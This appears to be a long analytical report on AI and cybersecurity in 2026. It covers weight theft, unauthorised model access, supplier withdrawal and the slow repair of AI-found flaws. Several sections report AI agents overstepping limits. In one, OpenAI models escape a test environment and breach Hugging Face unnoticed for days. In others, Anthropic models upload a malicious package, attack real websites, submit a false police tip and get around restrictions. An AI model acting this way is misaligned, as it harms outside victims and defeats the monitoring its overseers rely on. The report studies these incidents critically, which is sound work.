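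In practice, the risk lies somewhere between the two columns. Agencies with separate AI systems may still run them on the same operating system, and agencies that share a model may give it different permissions.

### Stealing a model

Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but copying its finished parameters, or *weights*, takes almost none. A thief could run the model unmonitored and train away its safeguards. If a government used the same model, the thief could also test attacks on the stolen copy until one worked, without the government seeing the failed attempts.

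Industry estimates put Mythos at about 8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights would take up 8 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. Sending them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 18 hours. If the company limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take 74 days, giving staff much longer to notice.

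In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the American research institute RAND proposed five levels of protection, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
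| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below level three. Reuters could not verify the report, according to The Jerusalem Post. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen thinks improving would require the companies to cut systems off from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. These measures could slow the development of new models, so a company in a close race has a reason to delay them.

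*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic objected to RAND's assessment because RAND had made it without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact level RAND assigned. But Anthropic had said in its own August risk report that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using new chains of zero-days, and that no leading developer could stop them. The company and its critics therefore agree on the main point, that a determined state could probably get in.

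Two reported break-ins at OpenAI give some reason to doubt that the companies can keep out even weaker attackers. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes a break-in by three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm. Neither case shows that an intruder could have reached the model weights, which a company should guard much more closely than its messages.

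Besides model weights, spies might want the unpublished methods behind December's encryption weaknesses, which Anthropic and OpenAI presumably keep on their own networks. If a capable state can break into those networks, secrecy may protect the old algorithms for less time than the companies hope.

### Using or copying a model without its weights

In April 2026, outsiders used Mythos Preview without stealing the model itself. SiliconANGLE (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private online forum got access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. They used it regularly afterwards, though reportedly not for hacking. They provided screenshots and a live demonstration as proof of their use. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

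According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report describes how a few contractors at firms that label data for the company exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. They could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained the access within 90 minutes. Nobody took the weights or reached customers' data. This is probably the episode Bloomberg reported, since its story came out two weeks after the forum members got in.

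Stronger protection for the weights does little to stop someone with a working key, and every organisation that gets access is another place where a key can leak. Anthropic extended its restricted programme from about 50 organisations to about 200. If each had a 1% chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak would rise from 39% to 87%. Restricting access also hinders defenders, since the new members include power and water companies, which have good reasons to search their own systems for flaws.

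A rival can also copy much of a model's ability through *distillation*, which means asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. This can be cheap. At an illustrative price of $20 per million tokens, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $20,000. The copy is imperfect, but its owner decides which safeguards it has. Anthropic included illicit distillation among the seven kinds of misuse in its September report. A distillation case was the only misuse in the report that involved Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos class.

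Companies that sell access to their models can't prevent distillation completely, because a copier's questions may look like those of an ordinary customer. The companies can look for groups of accounts that ask suspiciously similar questions, or limit how many questions each account may ask. A copier can respond by opening more accounts.

### When a supplier withdraws

An institution can lose access to a model through a dispute with its supplier, without any theft or attack. In early 2026, Anthropic wanted to bar the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then blacklisted the company. Yet in April the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. This exception suggests that the department could not easily do without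 Anthropic.

In June, the US government interrupted access to two of Anthropic's models. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to approved users. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar anyone who was not a US national from using either model, wherever they were. Anthropic withdrew both from all its customers, presumably because it had no quick way to check everyone's nationality. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 from 26 June. The department then lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored general access on 1 July.

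The interruption lasted 19 days and probably did limited harm, because few customers can have depended on models that were three days old. If the order had come a year later, it could have stopped work in many offices without warning. A second American supplier might not help a foreign ministry, since the Commerce Department could send that company the same letter. European banks that Anthropic had left out of its early Mythos programme had already faced a milder version of this problem, and the French company Mistral AI began developing a model for them.

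The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider calls a similar problem in war the capability/vulnerability paradox. A military that fights better because of a technology also gives its enemies a reason to attack that technology. The more it depends on the technology, and the easier the technology is to disrupt, the more an enemy gains by striking first. An army that chose its targets with a model in a distant data centre would have to defend the data centre and the connection to it, as well as its own troops.

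The Pentagon's dispute and the June order show how much an enemy could disrupt by cutting off a single supplier, although neither was an enemy attack of the kind Schneider discusses. An enemy might not need to damage anything if it could persuade a government that a model was compromised, because the government might then withdraw the model.

Spreading work among suppliers helps with disputes of this kind. If two suppliers each have an independent 2% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that both fail that year is 0.04%. The Pentagon has moved toward using several suppliers, both on GenAI.mil and on its classified networks. But a second supplier helps only if the agency can switch to it, and an AI agent built and tested on one model may behave differently on another.

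### Break-ins by the companies' own agents

The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was not working for an attacker. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that on 16 July, Hugging Face announced it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous agent. It didn't know who was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI said the attack had come from its own models.

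OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. According to ITPro, the test was supposed to run in an isolated environment, with some of the models' usual restrictions switched off. The models got out and reached Hugging Face's internal datasets and users' credentials. *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days* (Smith, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the agent spent days on the attack and that OpenAI did not notice for a week.

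The isolation and the monitoring both failed, but the monitoring failure is harder to excuse because a company that tests hacking models should expect them to try to escape. OpenAI was also slow to explain itself. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts the victim's detailed account with OpenAI's short one.

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. If the agent had altered them, everyone who downloaded them could have been affected, so Hugging Face is also a single point of failure. OpenAI has since tightened controls on its test environment, which it says will slow its research.

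On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that the LiteLLM attackers had used. It also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs and that an unreleased research model attacked other organisations' systems. The same partner had built the tests in all four incidents, so one supplier's mistake affected several models.

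The false information about the simulation only partly explains the models' behaviour. Anthropic examined the incidents and found that Claude had tended to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. It also found that Claude was reckless, meaning willing to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic brought in METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently. It also paused some training and moved teams to security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

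In October, Anthropic disclosed another set of unintended actions on real websites, including government websites. The best-known involved a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it wrote to the police that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description.

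Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it, but the police called the two-month delay in finding and reporting it "unacceptable". In other cases, models exploited flaws on outside servers or got around restrictions to reach data that was for sale.

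In these October cases, Anthropic had deliberately given the models internet access, so they did not have to escape. It relied largely on written instructions to limit what they did. Such instructions fail if their author forgets to forbid a harmful action. Running the tests on copies of web pages would prevent the models from sending anything to the police, even if the instructions didn't forbid it. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

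### A control problem or a model problem

Some security experts think that talk of uncontrollable AI distracts from ordinary failures like these. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports their view that familiar security controls can manage the threat from hacking agents. The July incidents at Anthropic support this view, because blocking the test environment's outgoing traffic would have stopped the attacks regardless of the models' reasoning. The Hugging Face breach supports it less well, because OpenAI had tried to isolate its models and they got past the isolation.

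Khlaaf is more sceptical of the companies. If AI companies in effect set their own safety limits, as she and Myers West argue, the lesson of 2026 is that someone independent should approve a test environment before a company runs a hacking model in it. This seems right whether the models are reckless or merely badly confined, because in both companies' cases outsiders bore the consequences of a test they had not agreed to.

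American legislators have proposed a different remedy, the AI Kill Switch Act, which was introduced on 23 July and would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems. A switch would have been of little use to OpenAI during the week when it reportedly noticed nothing. If the switch stopped a whole model rather than a single agent, it would also cut off every agency that depended on that model.

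### The case for a few large providers

Concentration also has advantages. A large provider sees the activity of many users and can recognise an attack method when it reappears. Anthropic, for example, used what it learned from the operations described in its September report to improve its safeguards. If the same attackers had been spread across 50 small providers, each provider would have seen only a fragment of their activity, and few could have afforded a team of investigators.

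One mistake at a large provider can leave a great deal of activity unmonitored. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not block anything on the platforms where contractors rated its models. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious requests. About 50,000 people had produced some 133 million exchanges by the time Anthropic fixed the problem. The company later had a model search all of them, and staff who read the most worrying transcripts found no clear misuse. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that it had similar problems it didn't know about.

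A provider that runs a model on its own computers can also fix a flaw once for everyone, whereas the developer of an open-weight model depends on users to install the new version. In the example of the 50 agencies, if the provider could restore the shared model for all of them in one week, a failure would mean 50 lost agency-weeks instead of 275. With a 2% chance of failure each year, the average loss would be one agency-week a year, the same as with separate systems.

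Better security could further strengthen the case for using a large provider. If the provider reduced its yearly chance of failure from 2% to 0.5%, the average loss would fall to a quarter of an agency-week. Few agencies could protect a model of their own even to level three. But a large provider may not spend enough on security. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

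Fewer failures on average are a good enough reason to share a model for work that can wait a week, such as market research or summarising reports, but not for work where a simultaneous failure would be dangerous, such as emergency services or air defence. Those services need a way to carry on without the model, and their staff have to practise doing so.

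## Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

The argument depends most on its fifth premise, that AI speeds up attacks more than it speeds up writing and installing fixes. An AI company can correct a model on its own servers for every customer at once, but most of the software governments depend on is harder to repair, because one group of people has to write the fix and thousands of others have to install it.

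### The case for each side

A software company has its own source code, while an attacker often has only the finished program. The company can also scan new code before release. One fix protects every customer who installs it, however many attackers know about the flaw.

The attacker's main advantage is that one open flaw is enough. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws. Let d be the chance that the defender fixes any given flaw in time, and a the chance that an attacker finds it. The attacker's chance of getting at least one usable flaw is

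1 − (1 − a(1 − d))²⁰.

| Attacker finds each flaw (a) | Defender fixes each flaw (d) | Chance of at least one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 18% |
| 50% | 90% | 64% |
| 50% | 98% | 18% |

In the second row, a model has made the attacker five times better at finding flaws, while the defender has not improved. To get back to the original risk, the defender has to cut the share of flaws left open by the same factor, from 10% to 2%. So the "one flaw is enough" argument doesn't settle whether defenders gain as much as attackers. A defender with an equally good model might well find 98% of the flaws, but finding them doesn't help until somebody repairs them.

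Repair is where the National Academies expect defenders to lag, because so much of it is coordination between people. If AI makes a share s of a job k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the job takes this fraction of its old time:

(1 − s) + s/k

Suppose, with invented figures, that AI works ten times faster than people and can do 90% of an attacker's job but only half of a defender's, because staff still have to test each fix and agree when to install it. The attacker would then finish in 19% of the old time and the defender in 55%, and even an infinitely fast model would only cut the defender's time to 50%.

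Attackers can also use tools that defenders can't yet trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says there are no standard ways to check the quality of AI tools, which holds back defenders in sectors where reliability is essential but doesn't hold back attackers. Models can also waste defenders' time. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), a model can write a plausible but false report of a flaw in seconds, and an expert may need hours or days to reject it. The paper also cites research in which automated checks caught only around 62% of malicious patches, which appear to fix a program but add a new flaw.

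Direct contests between AI agents look better for defenders. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 contests in which defending agents patched 54.3% of the flaws, while attacking agents got in 28.3% of the time. When the defenders also had to keep the system running and stop every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The paper calls this an equilibrium, which is too strong, since 23 contests could easily miss a real difference. The contests are good evidence that the technology doesn't inherently favour attackers, but they leave out most of the delays that institutions face, presumably including the wait for a manager's approval before patching.

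Broader reviews don't conclude that either side will gain more overall. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* lists 44 ways AI could affect the balance, some helping attackers and others helping defenders. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, argues that the advantage will vary from tool to tool and that decisions about research and deployment can change it. If that is right, we should learn more from repair records than from a general theory of offence and defence.

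### What happened to the flaws Mythos found

Anthropic's Project Glasswing provides the best public records of software repairs. It has two parts that people often confuse. Partner organisations search their own software with Mythos Preview, and Anthropic separately scans open-source software that other people maintain.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, reports that in the first month or so, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model considered high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Anthropic gave no overall repair rate for the partners, but some appear to have been repairing flaws quickly. Mozilla fixed all 271 of the Firefox vulnerabilities it counted, and a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches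 as usual.

The much gloomier September figures on disclosure and fixes come from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and cover Anthropic's open-source scan, not the partners' 10,000 flaws. Of the scan's 26,153 findings, 9.8% had been disclosed to the software's maintainers. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 (0.8%) as fixed, while its dashboard listed 421 (1.6%), and Garrity could not reconcile the two numbers.

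Both percentages also have a misleading denominator, because the 26,153 findings were candidates, which Anthropic counts before anyone checks whether they are real. The share of *reported* flaws that maintainers have fixed is more informative. The November figures below come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026). Openwall (2026), which hosts an open-source security mailing list, quoted the May figures for reports and fixes.

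| Anthropic's open-source scan | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been fixed doubled, but the backlog tripled. Over these 164 days, maintainers received about 149 reports and fixed about 23 flaws each week. They would have had to fix flaws more than six times as fast to keep the backlog from growing.

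The share fixed by November seems low even allowing for how recent many of the reports were. Even if all 629 fixes had been for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those 1,596 reports would still have had no known fix more than five months later. The software industry's usual deadline is 90 days. Some of the 967 probably never needed a fix, since Anthropic had sent most of the May reports to maintainers without checking them first. Anthropic also misses some fixes that maintainers make without announcing them.

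### Where the work piles up

Anthropic checks some flaws before it reports them. Its staff or one of six outside security firms reproduces the flaw, judges its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes a report. The maintainer then has to design and release a patch. By November, the firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers through this route. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic says many confirmed flaws were waiting because nobody had the capacity to report them.

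Anthropic can shorten its own queue by skipping the checks, as it did for 3,225 of the 5,087 reports it had sent by November. In October it also launched a free scanner for open-source projects, and no person reviews the scanner's reports before the maintainers get them. The maintainers, who are often volunteers, then have to do the checking. Several had already told Anthropic that they were severely overloaded, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

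Companies patch their own code much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool called Claude Security, its customers used a public model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is about 700 a week, compared with 23 a week in the open-source scan. Anthropic didn't say how serious these vulnerabilities were, and easy ones may account for much of the difference. But the comparison suggests that patching speed depends more on who owns the code, and whether the owner pays people to fix it, than on whether a model can write a patch.

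Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic expected the public to trust it without details. Withholding the details of an unpatched flaw is sensible, but outsiders then can't tell whether it remains unpatched because the maintainer is slow or because the report was poor. Garrity also had doubts about the reports, because the ledger listed more withdrawn and duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). In one small case, the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five vulnerability reports, of which one was correct, one described an ordinary bug and three were mistaken.

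The dispute over severity matters because an overloaded maintainer has to decide what to fix first. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and maintainers rated 51.3% that way. (Press reports put the maintainers' figure at about 60%, which is higher than the one in Garrity's own post.) The outside firms' ratings were closer to the maintainers'. The firms confirmed 62.4% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had rated as serious, and the maintainers' ratings imply that they agreed with at most 56% of Claude's serious ratings. When a model marks nine flaws in ten as urgent, its ratings give a maintainer almost no help in choosing between them, even if half of the flaws really are urgent.

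### Old systems, purchasing and deadlines

A released fix doesn't protect an agency until somebody installs it, and some systems will never get one because their makers no longer issue fixes. If models find new flaws in these *unsupported* systems, only attackers benefit. In June 2026, the heads of six cyber agencies called such systems "strategic liabilities" in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*.

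An agency can isolate an old system quickly, but replacing it is slow. Officials have to secure the budget, write the requirements, compare bids and move years of records without interrupting the service. Defensive AI is also hard to evaluate before buying. GAO found no widely accepted criteria for judging what generative AI can do in attack or defence, so a buyer must either trust the vendor's figures or run its own tests, which requires scarce experts.

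Federal agencies have also been slow to make changes they have known about for years, such as the move to post-quantum encryption. Auditors have warned that this delay could expose sensitive data to later decryption (Geller, 2026, *US government lagging in transition to post-quantum encryption, GAO finds*).

Deadlines are the government's most direct way to speed up repair, but some are still too long, such as the 20 days for the Node.js fix. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a June 2026 executive order requires CISA to issue binding directives to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems. Shorter deadlines help an agency decide what to do first but don't provide the staff to do it, and these directives don't apply to a town's waterworks.

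The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, argues that CISA is now too weak to offer "meaningful defense" against AI-assisted attacks. That seems exaggerated, since in the autumn of 2026 CISA was still setting deadlines, publishing guidance and responding to many break-ins. But a wave of fast attacks takes its specialists away from the slower work of helping others repair their systems.

### GAO on defensive AI

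Defenders have used simpler kinds of AI for decades. According to GAO's November 2026 assessment, generative AI now lets them search source code for flaws, read large amounts of network data quickly, and update their scans as new vulnerabilities become known. All three tasks involve a lot of reading, which is also where models save attackers the most labour.

Most of the difficulties GAO lists concern people and institutions. Its experts mentioned cost, a shortage of AI skills, poor data, trouble connecting new tools to old ones, and outdated rules. Several also blamed fragmented regulation and a failure to share data. An agency that doesn't learn about attacks on other agencies has to discover each one for itself, whereas attackers can all download the same framework. GAO judges that the government as a whole is "still not operating at a pace commensurate with" the threats.

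### Is the attackers' lead temporary?

Many people who agree that foundation models make national security weaknesses easier to exploit expect this to be temporary. Anthropic describes an "interim period" in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly, followed by a period in which developers catch most flaws before release. The National Academies expect something similar if investment continues.

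The optimistic argument assumes that the stock of old flaws will run out. Suppose important software contains 10,000 serious flaws, and each year programmers add 1,000 and maintainers fix 3,000. The stock then falls by 2,000 a year and is gone in five years. But if programmers use AI to write far more code and add 3,000 flaws a year, the stock never shrinks. Unsupported systems get no fixes, so waiting doesn't make them safer.

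The length of the transition also affects how much harm it does. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a flaw as attracting new attackers at a rate that depends on how many are already using it, much as an infection spreads. If the number of attackers doubles every five days, a fix on day 20 allows five times as many attacks as a fix on day 10. The paper also includes a version in which attackers eventually lose interest, which is more realistic for old flaws. In another scenario, defenders patch fast enough but fall behind because they don't find flaws fast enough. Open-source maintainers currently have the opposite problem, finding flaws faster than they can patch them, but a small agency with custom software that nobody has scanned could fall behind on finding them.

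History gives some reason to expect a long transition. The National Academies compare the present with the late 1990s, when organisations connected their computers to the internet much faster than they learned to protect them. Safer programming, reporting rules and cyber insurance developed gradually, partly in response to serious incidents.

The transition will probably end at different times for different defenders. A browser maker with paid engineers and automatic updates may already be gaining on attackers. The evidence so far suggests that volunteers maintaining a software library are falling behind, and a utility with unsupported controllers may stay behind until it replaces them.

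### Two warnings and what followed

The June statement came from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The agencies expected AI models to transform "both offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" and described the timeline as "not years, it is months". Press coverage was less balanced, presenting the statement as a forecast that AI would breach government defences within months. Most of the agencies' advice was familiar: disconnect what needn't be online, patch faster, deal with old systems, limit who can log in, and rehearse for a breach.

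On 27 August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, signed an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). They predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months. They asked governments to fund services that lack the staff or budget to defend themselves, and AI companies to provide access, money and training. Many of the signatories had a commercial interest because they sell AI or security products. Some also shared responsibility for the alarm. The letter followed incidents in which AI models had escaped their test environments and breached organisations (Crellin's *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (2026)).

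The prediction that attacks would spread has held up well. By the end of November, CISA was dealing with Artex and similar tools at every level of American government. The prediction that attacks would become more sophisticated has held up less well. These attackers mostly used familiar techniques, and there is still no public case in which AI helped someone damage a power or water supply.

There is less sign of the surge in defence that the signatories called for. Known fixes from Anthropic's open-source scan rose from 97 in late May to 421 around the start of September, roughly 22 a week, and then to 629 by 2 November, roughly 24 a week. This is only one programme, and companies may have fixed many more flaws in private. Experts consulted for *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026), by the American research firm IANS, thought the hard part would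 be turning AI tools into readiness, which takes trained staff and basic security work.

### Which policies would help

Glasswing aims to give defenders a model before attackers have an equivalent. Its value depends on how long the lead lasts and how much defenders repair in that time. On one simulated network, open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by about seven months. At 23 fixes a week, defenders would complete about 700 open-source fixes in seven months, against a November backlog of 4,458. Partners repairing their own products would do much better. The National Academies think restricted access can give defenders time but is unlikely to last as models spread around the world.

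The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, creates another form of early access. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the Treasury, the NSA and CISA must develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days. The deadline for designing this framework is 1 August (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026).

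Thirty days is long enough to learn what a model can do and to search a few critical systems, but not to repair much. At the rates in the open-source scan, a month would produce about 2,700 new candidate flaws and about 100 fixes. Early access therefore helps most if the government uses it to decide which systems to isolate or watch until fixes arrive. The scheme is voluntary, so it can't cover an open-weight model from a foreign company that declines to take part.

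The order's clearinghouse addresses the bottleneck more directly. In July the administration announced that the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle and led by the Treasury, was already running (The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). It is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm which are real, and help with repairs and the distribution of patches. A shared list could stop several companies from sending the same report to the same overworked maintainer. At the launch, though, the White House told reporters only that Gold Eagle was receiving intelligence and prioritising patches (CyberScoop). Prioritising helps, but somebody still has to write, test and install the fixes.

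The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This would raise R, the expected punishment in the cost rule, for criminals whom American police can reach, but it would do little to deter foreign intelligence officers.

Funding for small utilities probably buys the most improvement per dollar, because they have the fewest staff. According to GRC Report's *White House Unveils AI Security Framework Built on Industry Cooperation*, the order's defensive tools are meant to reach rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A tool alone could make things worse for a waterworks with one computer technician, who would get a longer list of flaws and no more time to deal with them. Money for a second technician, or for a contractor to put a barrier between the pumps and the internet, would help even with controllers that nobody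 can patch.

GAO lists 16 policy options without recommending any of them. Better sharing of threat information and better use of basic precautions would help defenders with little risk. Some options for governing AI tools would make defence safer but slower, such as requiring human authorisation before AI takes a consequential security action. In the earlier example of a three-hour attack, the attackers would succeed if every response had to wait for staff. An agency could avoid this by letting AI cut off suspicious accounts immediately, since staff can easily restore them, while requiring approval before AI shuts down a hospital's network.

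GAO also suggests that critical security functions have a fallback that doesn't rely on generative AI, such as simple rules or a manual procedure. This would let defenders keep working if their AI tool failed or its supplier withdrew it, though it wouldn't make them faster on an ordinary day.

### Who is left out of restricted access

A programme with about 200 members leaves out most of the world's hospitals, town councils and software projects. Those left out can use public models, which already find many flaws, but the safeguards on these models also hinder defenders. For instance, when Claude Fable 5 flags a request about cybersecurity, a less capable model answers instead. Security professionals can ask Anthropic to lift some restrictions, but a small utility may not employ anyone who could apply.

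Restricting access to a model is easier to justify when it mainly helps with writing exploits, which most defenders don't need to do. The case is weaker when the model helps find and repair flaws, because defenders without access lose that help, while attackers may get a similar ability from an open-weight model some months later.

Foreign governments depend on Washington as well as the company for access. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) argues that access to the leading models is becoming part of a country's cyber defence and that someone else can revoke it, as non-Americans learned in June. A foreign ministry that lost access while repairing its systems would still have the list of flaws it had found, but it would have to finish the repairs with whatever public or open-weight models it could get, which attackers could also get.
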